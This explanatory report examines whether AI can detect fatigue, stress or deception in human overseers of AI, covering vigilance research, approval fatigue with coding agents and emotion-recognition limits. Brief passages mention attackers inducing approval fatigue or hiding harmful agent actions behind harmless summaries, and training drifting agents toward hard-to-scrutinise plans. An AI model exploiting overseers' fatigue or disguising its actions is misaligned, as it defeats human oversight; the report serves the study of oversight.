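# Can AI systems reliably detect fatigue, stress or deception in the people who oversee AI?

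## What does it mean to monitor the people who oversee AI?

A human overseer watches an AI system while it operates and steps in when it errs. Some laws now require this oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for high-risk AI systems because technical safeguards leave some risks in place. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring and intervening, and consider it effective if it makes harm from the AI system less likely and less severe.

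People who oversee AI get tired, overloaded and careless, and a few might lie about what they checked. Some researchers therefore propose using machines to monitor them. This is usually called operator state monitoring, which means estimating a worker's fatigue, stress or similar condition from sensors or behaviour while they work.

Jobs overseeing AI vary a good deal. In an air traffic control room, for example, software predicts where each aircraft will go, warns of possible collisions and recommends routes that avoid them. The controller continuously accepts, changes or overrides these recommendations, because aircraft can't stop in mid-air while the controller decides. A supervisor monitors several sectors of airspace and can split a sector when it gets too busy for one person.

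A radiologist reviews an AI tool's readings of head scans one case at a time. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. The radiologist looks at the same images and decides whether the tool is right, knowing that either a missed bleed or a needless intervention can hurt the patient.

A software developer using a coding agent is also overseeing AI. The agent writes and runs code over many steps, occasionally stopping to ask for permission, which the developer grants or refuses. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term "approval fatigue" for what happens after enough of these requests, when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The developer is also the user who wants the task finished, and often has no supervisor, set shifts or colleague waiting to take over, so a monitoring scheme that suits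 a control room may not work here.

### Tired, stressed, overloaded or lying

People use "tired" and "stressed" loosely, and so does some of the research. Four conditions need separating.

Sleepiness is the urge to sleep, caused by too little sleep or by working at hours when a person would normally be asleep. Mental fatigue comes from the work itself. *Cognitive Fatigue and Cognitive Security* (Streilein, 2019), a set of slides from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, defines it as a decline in mental resources under sustained demand, independent of sleepiness. A radiologist who slept well can still have it by the end of a long list of scans. Acute stress is the short-lived response of body and mind to threat or pressure, and it can begin within minutes of starting a shift. Mental workload is how much of a person's limited attention and memory the task is using at the moment. Workload drops when the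 task gets easier, but fatigue lingers.

An air traffic controller can have a high workload in a crowded sector and still handle it well, so high workload is not a fault in the worker. Having too little to do can also be a problem, because people are bad at staying watchful through long stretches of passive monitoring.

In the field, these conditions often occur together. Rabat (2025), in *Fatigue and management of warfighter mental endurance*, notes that mental fatigue in military operations coincides with poor sleep, disrupted body clocks and other stressors. Distinguishing them still matters because the remedies differ. Someone who is sleepy needs sleep, someone worn down by three hours of the same task may only need a different task, and an overloaded controller needs fewer aircraft. A supervisor who sees only an "impaired" alarm can't tell which remedy is needed.

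Deception is different in kind from fatigue and stress. To deceive is to intend to mislead someone about a particular claim. A developer who skimmed four hundred lines of code and tells her team that she read them all is deceiving them, even if she is rested, calm and has a light workload. No sensor can measure this deception directly, because it consists of her statement, her belief about whether it is true, and her purpose in making it. An exhausted reviewer who says he checked every item, and sincerely but wrongly believes it, has said something false without lying.

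Philosophical work on oversight makes a similar distinction. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an overseer is effective only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes these more plainly as the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own actions (not being fatigued or drunk, for instance), and the motivation to do the job properly. Fatigue threatens self-control. Deception relates to intentions, though an overseer can be poorly motivated without deceiving anyone, as when a bored reviewer openly skims.

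Detecting fatigue and detecting lies are different problems. Sleepiness might show in a person's eyes or voice whatever they are talking about. To detect a lie, a system has to connect a signal to a particular statement and to what the speaker believes about it.

### The Lincoln Laboratory proposal

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre funded by the US government, has described how overseers could be monitored through bodily signals. Streilein argues in his slides that people make many of their errors when they rely on fast, intuitive judgement, and that fatigue makes biased judgement more likely. Because biases are hard to detect and correct, he suggests addressing fatigue instead. He adds that a motivated attacker could treat a tired person as the weak point in a system. He expects people to remain part of automated systems, and argues that unobtrusive sensing can detect their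 fatigue and that the right countermeasure can then restore their performance.

In MIT News' *Stressed on the job?*, his colleague Michael Pietrucha, a tactical systems specialist and retired Air Force colonel, argued that engineers constantly check whether the machine is working but seldom check on the human beside it. Another colleague, Megan Blackwell, who had helped lead the laboratory's internal research in biology, pointed to the long record of accidents caused by human error. "If you can monitor the human, you could intervene before something bad happens," she said.

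The system they envisaged would start with sensors for voice, face, heart rate, eye movement and brain activity, including EEG, which records the brain's electrical signals through the scalp. Voice is included because speech requires very precise timing between the vocal folds, tongue, lips and jaw, so a change in how the brain is working could show up as a change in that timing. Software can measure how long each speech sound lasts and how closely the movements are coordinated.

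A model would then learn what is normal for one person by tracking these signals while the person does tiring tasks. It would look for departures from that baseline and predict whether each one will lead to mistakes. Streilein said that people compensate for stress and fatigue, so the system has to predict when they will fail to compensate, "and to only intervene then."

The simplest interventions are coffee, brighter light or fresh air. The system might go further and suggest changing shifts or handing the task to a colleague or a machine. The researchers also mention mild electrical stimulation of the brain. In the most extreme case, an AI "teammate" would decide to eject a fighter pilot who had lost consciousness. The first planned test subjects were intelligence analysts, chosen partly because they sit at a computer in an ordinary room, as many overseers of AI do.

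Other groups are building similar loops. David Kaber's laboratory at Oregon State University classifies an operator's workload from wearable sensors within seconds and uses the result to adjust the automation, according to the university's *Research tackles human-AI teaming for critical decision-making*. *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness* (2025) presents models that estimate an operator's trust and grasp of the situation as well as workload. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory is developing operator state monitoring for helicopter crews. Besides bodily sensors, a system could use data on how someone works or the conditions they work in.

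Lincoln Laboratory has since taken to sea a more modest system, CREW, which it developed with the Naval Health Research Center. CREW collects sleep and fatigue data from wearable devices, most recently smart rings. Lamkin (2026) reports in *NHRC Showcases CREW Fatigue Risk Monitoring System at Pentagon Lab Day* that both commanders and sailors can see the data. Investigators cited crew fatigue after the destroyer Fitzgerald collided with a merchant ship in 2017. According to Military Times' *Starlink Oura rings to help monitor sailor fatigue underway* (2025), government auditors told the Navy in 2021 to collect fatigue data systematically. MIT Lincoln Laboratory quotes the captain of the USS Somerset, who wants CREW so that he can make better decisions about workloads and schedules. Using fatigue data to plan schedules is much less ambitious than having a machine judge, minute by minute,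 whether an analyst is still fit to work.

### Three links that can each break

Every version of the idea works only if the signal tracks the overseer's state, that state makes oversight worse, and the alarm leads to an action that helps. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two are met.

Researchers measure mental load by asking people, scoring their performance, watching their behaviour or recording their bodies. Recording bodily signals doesn't interrupt the work, but the signals also change for reasons unrelated to mental load. A racing heart may come from a near-collision on the screen or from climbing a flight of stairs. Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem in *REVELIO*, and it is part of why they combine several kinds of measurement. Rabat writes that experienced leaders can spot mental fatigue and that monitoring technology still cannot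 match them.

As Streilein's remark about compensation implies, a controller can be measurably tired and still catch everything. A wide-awake overseer can also miss an error for reasons unrelated to alertness. According to Gaube and colleagues, the relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them, interpret them correctly, and have the authority and a workable way to intervene. Fatigue mostly affects noticing and interpreting. Being well rested won't help if the software doesn't display the cue or the radiologist cannot change the report.

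In *Predicting changes in performance due to cognitive fatigue*, Heaton, Williamson and colleagues (2020) tried to predict performance directly from speech and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. They had 29 US service members do computer-based mental tasks for two hours, and predicted how much each person's performance changed in the first half of the session. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.68, a respectable result for a study of this size, so the signals accounted for a bit under half of the variation between people. However, the researchers took the recordings before and after the two hours, which leaves open whether a live system could have raised an alarm in time. They also measured performance on cognitive tests, not on finding an AI system's mistakes.

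Even a correct alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. In a control room, someone qualified has to be free to take over, and a handover in the middle of a developing conflict is itself risky. A hospital with one radiologist on duty at 4 a.m. may be unable to act. The developer already gets pop-ups all day, and the alarm adds another. Streilein, one of the laboratory's researchers, said that much work remained to understand the effects of different interventions and to validate their safety.

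Suppose, as an invented example, that fatigue accounts for a quarter of the AI errors that overseers miss. A detector identifies 80% of the fatigued overseers, and the action that follows restores their alertness half the time. If the errors are spread evenly among the fatigued overseers, the scheme prevents 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.10 of all missed errors, or one in ten. A perfect detector would raise that only to one in eight, while a remedy that always worked would double it to one in five, even with the original detector.

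### What a detector's score means

To score a detector, researchers need ground truth, an independent record of the person's real state, which is hard to get. *Non-Invasive Physiological Biomarkers of Cognitive Fatigue* (Ciccarelli, Rao and colleagues, 2021), a report on Lincoln Laboratory's own experiments, treats the psychomotor vigilance test as the gold standard for alertness. In this short reaction-time test, slow or missed responses show lowered alertness. For mental workload, researchers often label the data by task difficulty. *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (2026) does this with 11 participants and "easy" and "hard" tasks. The researchers also collected participants' own workload ratings but did not compare them with the model's output. A model trained this way learns to recognise which task someone is doing, not necessarily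 whether they feel overloaded.

Once there is a ground truth, the rest is counting. Imagine 100 overseers on a night shift, 10 of whom are truly impaired by fatigue, and a detector that flags some of them:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Unimpaired | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is how common the state is in the group, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of impaired people whom the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of unimpaired people whom it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Some papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate, or 90% here. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 8 of 17, or about 47%, and it falls as the state gets rarer.

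Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, which is the score at which the alarm sounds. With a lower threshold, the same detector might catch 9 of the 10 impaired people and wrongly flag 20 of the others. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen impaired person a higher score than a randomly chosen unimpaired one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. On the night shift, an AUC of 0.9 would mean that the detector ranks 810 of the 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs correctly, but the number of alarms would still depend on the threshold.

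Lincoln Laboratory's results show how much an AUC depends on what is being detected. In one experiment, volunteers heard a string of digits and then a sentence, repeated the sentence aloud, and then recalled the digits. More digits meant a higher load. The researchers recorded 17 people and used the 11 with good recordings from every sensor. With 60 trials, or about six minutes of data, EEG separated low from high load with an AUC of 0.99. Voice reached 0.89, video of the face 0.84, and all three together 1.00. These AUCs are very high, but they are for detecting differences in how many digits a person was holding in memory, which didn't require anyone to be tired.

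The same report describes a test closer to real work. Participants flew a simulated helicopter around an airfield in virtual reality for about 90 minutes, and Ciccarelli and colleagues analysed six of them. Reaction times tended to be slower afterwards, which suggests that the flying tired people. The researchers then used speech from just before each take-off to predict whether the next circuit would be steady or erratic. They had some success predicting how well the pilot held a heading, but their results for other measures of flying were closer to chance. The link between voice and flying also differed from person to person, and only one participant was an expert helicopter pilot. The researchers urge repeating the study with at least thirty people.

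It is hard to judge the technology from either the 0.99 or the near-chance results without knowing what decision the detector will inform. In the night shift example, if an alarm only puts a private suggestion to take a short break on the overseer's own screen, nine needless suggestions are acceptable for the sake of finding eight tired people. If an alarm takes people off duty, the same detector sends nine fit overseers away and leaves two impaired ones at their desks, perhaps trusted more than before. If an alarm goes on a personnel file as evidence that someone lied, nine false accusations per hundred people would be indefensible.

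How accurate the monitoring must be also depends on the time scale. A ship's captain planning next week's watches can use a rough estimate of who has slept badly, and an error about one sailor on one night does little damage. A system that hands an air traffic controller's sector to someone else has to be right about that person in the next few minutes.

A claim of reliability has to be quite specific before anyone can test it. For air traffic control, the claim might be that a system can use ten minutes of ordinary radio speech to identify at least eight in ten controllers whose ability to detect conflicts between aircraft has measurably declined. The system would also have to identify them early enough for a relief controller to take over, and wrongly flag no more than one in a hundred of the other controllers per shift.

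## How much do fatigue and stress harm oversight?

Monitoring overseers for fatigue can improve oversight only if fatigue is one of the reasons they miss errors. Psychologists have shown many times that people doing some kinds of work get worse the longer they keep watch. The evidence on overseeing AI is much newer, and a lot of it points to other causes of missed errors.

### Long watches and short nights

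In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his laboratory, people watched a pointer step around a clock-like dial and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour, and the same happened when they listened for sounds. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events over the course of a watch the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

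A radar operator might miss more submarines late in a watch because she has become worse at telling a faint echo from noise. She might also see the echo as well as ever but hesitate to report it, because hours of false leads have taught her that most echoes are nothing. Or she might not be looking at the screen. Only some of these problems are fatigue, since an operator who hesitates because she has learned that submarines are rare can be wide awake.

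In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 42 studies to measure how much people's ability to tell targets from non-targets fell as they kept watch. Across 138 experimental conditions, the average drop was 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. For fast tasks that used symbols such as digits and displayed everything needed for the judgement at once, the average drop was 0.47. Klein and Feltmate report that researchers have since challenged the idea that these drops show a loss of ability. False alarms are so rare in many of these experiments that it is hard to separate a real loss of ability from a growing reluctance to respond, or from people having stopped looking.

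The decline replicates well. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of grey images and responded to any that stayed on screen slightly longer than the rest. Their detection rate fell over time, and the drop was nearly eight times its standard error.

Judging an AI system's output is very different from spotting a slightly longer image, though. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley tested a task closer to it in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. Online volunteers imagined they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds the screen displayed four new three-digit numbers, and the volunteers pressed a key if the numbers, taken together, looked like malicious activity. Among the 180 people included in the analysis, the detection rate fell by about one percentage point between the first and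 last four minutes of a 12-minute session, which is compatible with no change. The researchers estimated that people's minds were off the task 5% of the time at the start and 7% at the end. The volunteers also got better at mentally averaging the numbers, which partly made up for these lapses. Twelve minutes is short, but the same laboratory had found a clear decline over 12 minutes in tasks that relied on the senses.

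Sleep loss has a clearer effect on simple attention. Klein and Feltmate report moderate-to-large effects on the psychomotor vigilance test after a sleepless night and after partial sleep loss of about four hours, even when the test lasts just three minutes. The test is therefore a decent guide for overseers whose job is mostly to notice that something has appeared. However, it involves no choice between responses, so it doesn't measure how much the same sleep loss harms the complex judgement that other overseers mostly rely on. A sleepy reviewer who reacts slowly on the test might or might not still work out that a program handles refunds wrongly.

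### Clicking "approve"

Most people who oversee coding agents answer one permission request after another rather than keeping watch in Mackworth's sense. The danger in this work is approval fatigue.

Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, has published the most direct figures. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. A high acceptance rate alone is little proof of fatigue, because most of the requests are for harmless, routine commands that users are right to approve. Users' rejection of 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval is more informative, because a developer too tired to read would presumably approve those too. However, plans may also come earlier in a session, when people are less tired.

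Anthropic then hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

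The catch rate fell sharply, by more than two-thirds, but it was already low. Early in a session, when repeated prompts could hardly have exhausted them, testers still let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. It's also unclear whether tiredness caused the decline. Someone who has approved fifty harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, much like the radar operator who has stopped believing in faint echoes. Approval fatigue may therefore involve little fatigue that a camera or heart-rate sensor could detect.

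The exact numbers call for caution because the testers were in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they had less reason to care. Anthropic was also making the case for replacing the prompts with its automated system, auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, other companies describe the same problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability. It adds that Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to cause it deliberately, or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

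### Reviewing an agent's work over time

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that people wore out when reviewing finished code, which takes minutes rather than the seconds needed to approve a command. The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In one task per round, the agent wrote code that passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

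Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so high confidence did not mean that a defect had been fixed. They fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, although fatigue would be expected to lower the rate. Between rounds, the researchers had told them how their first three solutions had done, and at least one participant began to suspect a trap. The feedback may have improved their performance, as it did for Mackworth's watchers.

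Participants also wore a smartwatch, but none of its heart or breathing measures reliably distinguished the defects they fixed from those they missed. Their bodily arousal drifted down over the session while their reviewing improved. The measures were averages over whole tasks and could have hidden brief lapses, and the study was too short to show what happens at the end of an eight-hour shift. Participants' behavior was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent more of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

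The researchers also traced how each review unfolded, and their counts give a breakdown of the 43 failures:

| Where the review went wrong | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
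| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

One task involved a billing program that ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should have come to zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed it, even if the person checking was alert. Some people may have settled for that easier check because they were tired, but they may also have been uninterested or not known what else to try.

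Two other studies, both outside coding, are consistent with this. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an automated judge of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted in its output. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people compared pairs of texts to spot AI-assisted writing, and their choices barely changed between the early, middle and late parts of a session.

There is even less evidence on stress. Several of the 12 AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment said they checked less when rushed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they also list time pressure among the factors that determine how closely people scrutinise an agent. But time pressure isn't quite the same as stress. A developer may skip tests to meet a deadline without feeling stressed,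 and stress may make some people check more. The smartwatch result, which showed no link between bodily stress and missed AI errors, is the closest thing here to a direct test.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues worry about a slower kind of damage. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them.

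Their argument begins with an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are for the rare times when the machine fails. A developer who no longer writes code has fewer chances to look for evidence, doubt an answer or learn about the program. She also loses track of the work because she is watching it instead of doing it. When something breaks, she has to understand code she didn't write and barely followed.

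Fatigue can also create a feedback loop through training. Companies often train and evaluate agents on signals such as user approval, and a tired or disengaged overseer tends to approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If the company counts those approvals as successes, training can push the next agent towards confident, oversimplified plans, even if nobody intends it. Those plans are harder to scrutinise, which makes the overseer's job harder still and the approvals even less meaningful.

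One objection is that people will adapt. They learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and may do the same with agents. On this view, the harm to people's thinking is real but modest and temporary, so there is little reason to design systems around it.

Mitchell and colleagues give three replies. First, a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while keeping track of a plan already running. Second, reports of lost attention and weakened thinking are accumulating, and an EEG study found reduced brain connectivity in people using a language model to write essays. Third, agents are changing faster than people can adjust, and some improvements in reasoning make certain failures worse, such as calls to tools that don't exist.

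The first reply is the most convincing. It gives a good reason not to rely on the search-engine comparison, though it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. The second is weaker, because neither a feeling of mental fog nor an EEG recorded during essay writing measures how many errors an overseer misses. A Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers, which Hallsworth describes in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, has the same limitation. It found 12% more mental fatigue among workers with a high degree of AI oversight, which supports the claim that oversight is tiring but doesn't show whether the fatigue makes people worse at it. As for the third reply, agents that improve quickly may also make fewer mistakes, and people are worst at noticing mistakes when they are rare.

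The coding experiment offers a small test of both sides. The heaviest users of agents should have missed more defects if overseeing agents had badly worn them down, and fewer if they had adapted well. Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between agent use and missed defects, but with only 36 participants, they could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect in either direction. Settling the question would require following the same overseers for months and measuring how many errors they catch.

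Even if Mitchell and colleagues are right, a fatigue detector would be poorly suited to finding the damage. A developer who has lost her intuition for code during a year of delegating can still arrive at work rested and cheerful, so a system that compares her with her normal state would find nothing wrong.

### Wide awake and still wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. One participant in the coding experiment ran the test cases and the required check, saw both pass, and assumed that the solution was correct. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a single success can be enough for people to trust the agent again. Tiredness probably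 makes automation bias worse, as Streilein argued in the Lincoln Laboratory slides, but the bias can also occur without it.

Lack of expertise may matter more than fatigue or stress. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but the trend makes sense, since someone who doesn't understand the code can't see what is wrong with it. The difficulty of the defect mattered even more, with success rates ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

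Some overseers don't have enough time to check the AI's work properly. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. If an employer sets a quota like that, even well-rested staff will miss errors.

Interfaces can make a careful decision nearly impossible. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products display a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

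The same paper examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the approval prompt was uninformative. In 80, including some of the same incidents, actions were approved automatically, as can happen when users turn prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. Annoyance with prompts partly explains this, but the user made the decision in advance, and there may have been nobody for a sensor to monitor when the mistake happened. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

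Incentives often reduce scrutiny too. A developer wants the task finished, and her employer may reward her for the amount of code she ships. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that the overseer be someone who doesn't benefit from approval, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. One participant in the coding experiment said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher, which is a choice about effort that a rested person can also make.

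### What share of missed errors could fatigue explain?

No one has measured how much fatigue and stress harm oversight of AI. That would require an independent record of the overseers' fatigue or stress and a reliable count of the AI errors they missed, and none of these studies has both.

Anthropic's experiment allows a rough estimate of how many misses a perfect system could have prevented. The 1,053 testers caught 143 dangerous commands and missed 910. If the system had kept everyone as sharp as they were early in the session, when they caught about 17%, they would have caught about 179. Those 36 extra catches amount to 4% of the misses. Among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts, catching 17% would have prevented about 12 of every 95 misses, or one in eight. Both figures are well below the quarter assumed in the earlier invented example, and both are based on the assumption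 that fatigue caused the whole decline, including any part that came from learned trust.

These estimates of fatigue's effect could still be too low for other jobs. Some testers may have started tired, in which case the early detection rate understates what a rested person would catch. The experiment also did not cover people working through the night. Fatigue probably explains a larger share of misses among control room operators watching a quiet screen for a rare event at 4 a.m. than among developers reading code after lunch.

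## Can a face or voice show what an overseer feels?

Emotion recognition software uses a person's face, voice or words to estimate whether they are angry, anxious, bored or happy. A control room supervisor might hope to use it to spot a controller who is panicking as traffic builds. The European Union bans most uses of it at work, but companies elsewhere have tried it in hiring and surveillance. The software has become very good at judging how people look and sound to others, but it is much less accurate at judging how they feel.

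### From facial movements to emotion words

The older method has two steps. The first is to describe how the face moves, usually with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. FACS divides visible movement into numbered action units, each matching a muscle or small group of muscles. Unit 4, for example, is a lowered brow. Human coders train for weeks and then work through video frame by frame. FACS has no codes for emotions, so a coder records unit 4 whether the person is furious or reading small print.

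The second step matches a combination of units to an emotion word. Anger is usually matched to units 4, 5, 7 and 23, which together make a wide-eyed scowl with tight lips. Happiness is matched to units 6 and 12, raised cheeks and raised lip corners. Many of these pairings go back to Charles Darwin, who stipulated rather than discovered them, according to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019).

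Software can now do the first step, though not perfectly. Barrett and colleagues report that it matched expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing photographs, but less than 83% of the time on everyday images in a 2017 competition. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the commercial program iMotions with an experienced human rater. Their agreement was 0.94 for joy and roughly 0.7 for other expressions, where 1 is perfect agreement. The program wrongly scored some people as sad because of their eyebrow shape or makeup, and others as afraid because they had large eyes. The researchers could leave people with abnormal readings out of their analysis, which an employer monitoring a night shift can't do.

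Newer systems can work without the recipes. Developers train a neural network on many thousands of labelled clips, and it learns which pixel patterns predict the labels. Speech systems learn from sound in a similar way. According to *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026), features that models learn from recordings have largely replaced features designed by hand. The output may be a category such as anger, or a position on a scale. The two most common scales are valence, from negative to positive, and activation (also called arousal), from calm to excited.

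The latest systems use large language models, which can process face, voice and words together. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* and list variation between people and between contexts among its central challenges.

### What the labels record

A network trained on labels learns to reproduce them, so their source matters. In acted recordings, the label is usually the emotion the actor was asked to perform. Giordano, Giacomelli and Graziosi (2026) point out in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* that this doesn't establish what a listener heard, let alone what the speaker felt.

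Other labels come from observers, who often disagree. *Beyond Text* (2026) reports how well observers agreed on IEMOCAP, a widely used collection of acted conversations, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.28 when they named the emotion, such as anger or frustration, but 0.68 when they rated valence, which is how positive or negative the speaker sounded.

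Current AI models can match human experts at judging emotions from faces. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models that take both images and text, using 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. The benchmark's creators had concluded that such models were on average barely better than guessing, but one of their prompts required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected three had to add 22 more. Hallmen and colleagues instead asked one yes-or-no question per emotion and used the probability that the model assigned to "yes". On the five emotions that the experts agreed about most, all eleven models agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did.

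However, an image generator made those portraits, so there were no real feelings to detect. The models were predicting what experts would see in a face, and the experts themselves sometimes disagreed widely. For one portrait, one expert rated relief at the maximum of 7 and two rated it absent.

That is good enough for some uses, such as searching a film archive for scenes that viewers will find sad. But a hospital checking whether a radiologist is anxious needs to know what she feels, and the closest thing to ground truth is usually her own report. Self-reports can be unreliable because people can be unaware of an emotion, unable to put it into words, or unwilling to admit it to an employer. Researchers have no better measure, though, since heart rate, sweating and brain activity don't reliably show which emotion a person is feeling either.

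### Angry, so scowling; scowling, so angry

Barrett and colleagues, who came from different theoretical traditions, reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on faces and emotion. They asked how reliably people scowl when angry, and how specific scowling is to anger. Scowling would be a reliable but not specific sign of anger if people scowled whenever they were angry, confused, hungry or sad. They also asked whether findings hold across situations and cultures. They add that experiments almost never settle whether observers can validly infer what someone feels from a facial movement.

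Laboratory experiments mostly test forward inferences, such as predicting that an angry person will scowl, by showing people something upsetting and filming their faces. Monitoring an overseer by camera always requires a reverse inference, such as concluding that a scowling person is angry, because the camera records only the face.

Even predicting a person's expression from a known emotion is unreliable. People scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, according to Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's lead author, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. The rest of the time they might cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. In pooled results for the six most-studied emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), people made the predicted expression in an average of 19% of emotional episodes.

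Much less is known about specificity, because most studies don't report how often people make the expression without the emotion. Barrett notes that people also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Smiles can be unreliable too. In a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight gave the smile with raised cheeks that supposedly marks real happiness, and all eight did so while interacting with someone. An overseer often sits alone at a screen and concentrates for hours, so she may smile little and scowl a lot whatever she feels.

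An invented example shows why specificity matters. Suppose a camera checks a software developer's face 1,000 times in a week, and she is angry at 40 of those moments. She scowls in 25% of the angry moments, which gives 10 scowls. She also scowls in 5% of the other 960, mostly while reading difficult code, which adds 48. Only 10 of the 58 scowls come from anger, so inferring anger from a scowl is right about 17% of the time.

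If she scowled in only 1% of the moments when she wasn't angry, about 51% of her scowls would mean anger. If she scowled in 10% of those moments, only about 9% would. In both cases, she scowls in 25% of the moments when she is angry. Few studies measure how often people scowl without being angry, so nobody knows which figure is closer for developers.

In this example, seeing a scowl does raise the probability that she is angry, from 4% to 17%. But not seeing one lowers it only to about 3%, and the camera misses 30 of the 40 angry moments.

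Barrett and colleagues similarly conclude that people make the expected expressions more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough to show what someone feels. For example, angry people sometimes scowl, but they don't always, and people also scowl for other reasons. They consider it premature to use software to judge what people feel from their facial movements. Detecting lies from a face would be even harder.

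Even professional actors don't consistently use stereotypical expressions to portray emotions. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) analysed 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker leaving a bar just as someone backs a Porsche into his motorcycle. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. The photographs were posed, so they can't show how the actors would look when they were really angry. But actors have good reason to make an emotion easy to recognise, which overseers at work usually don't.

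### A large effect that is too small for one person

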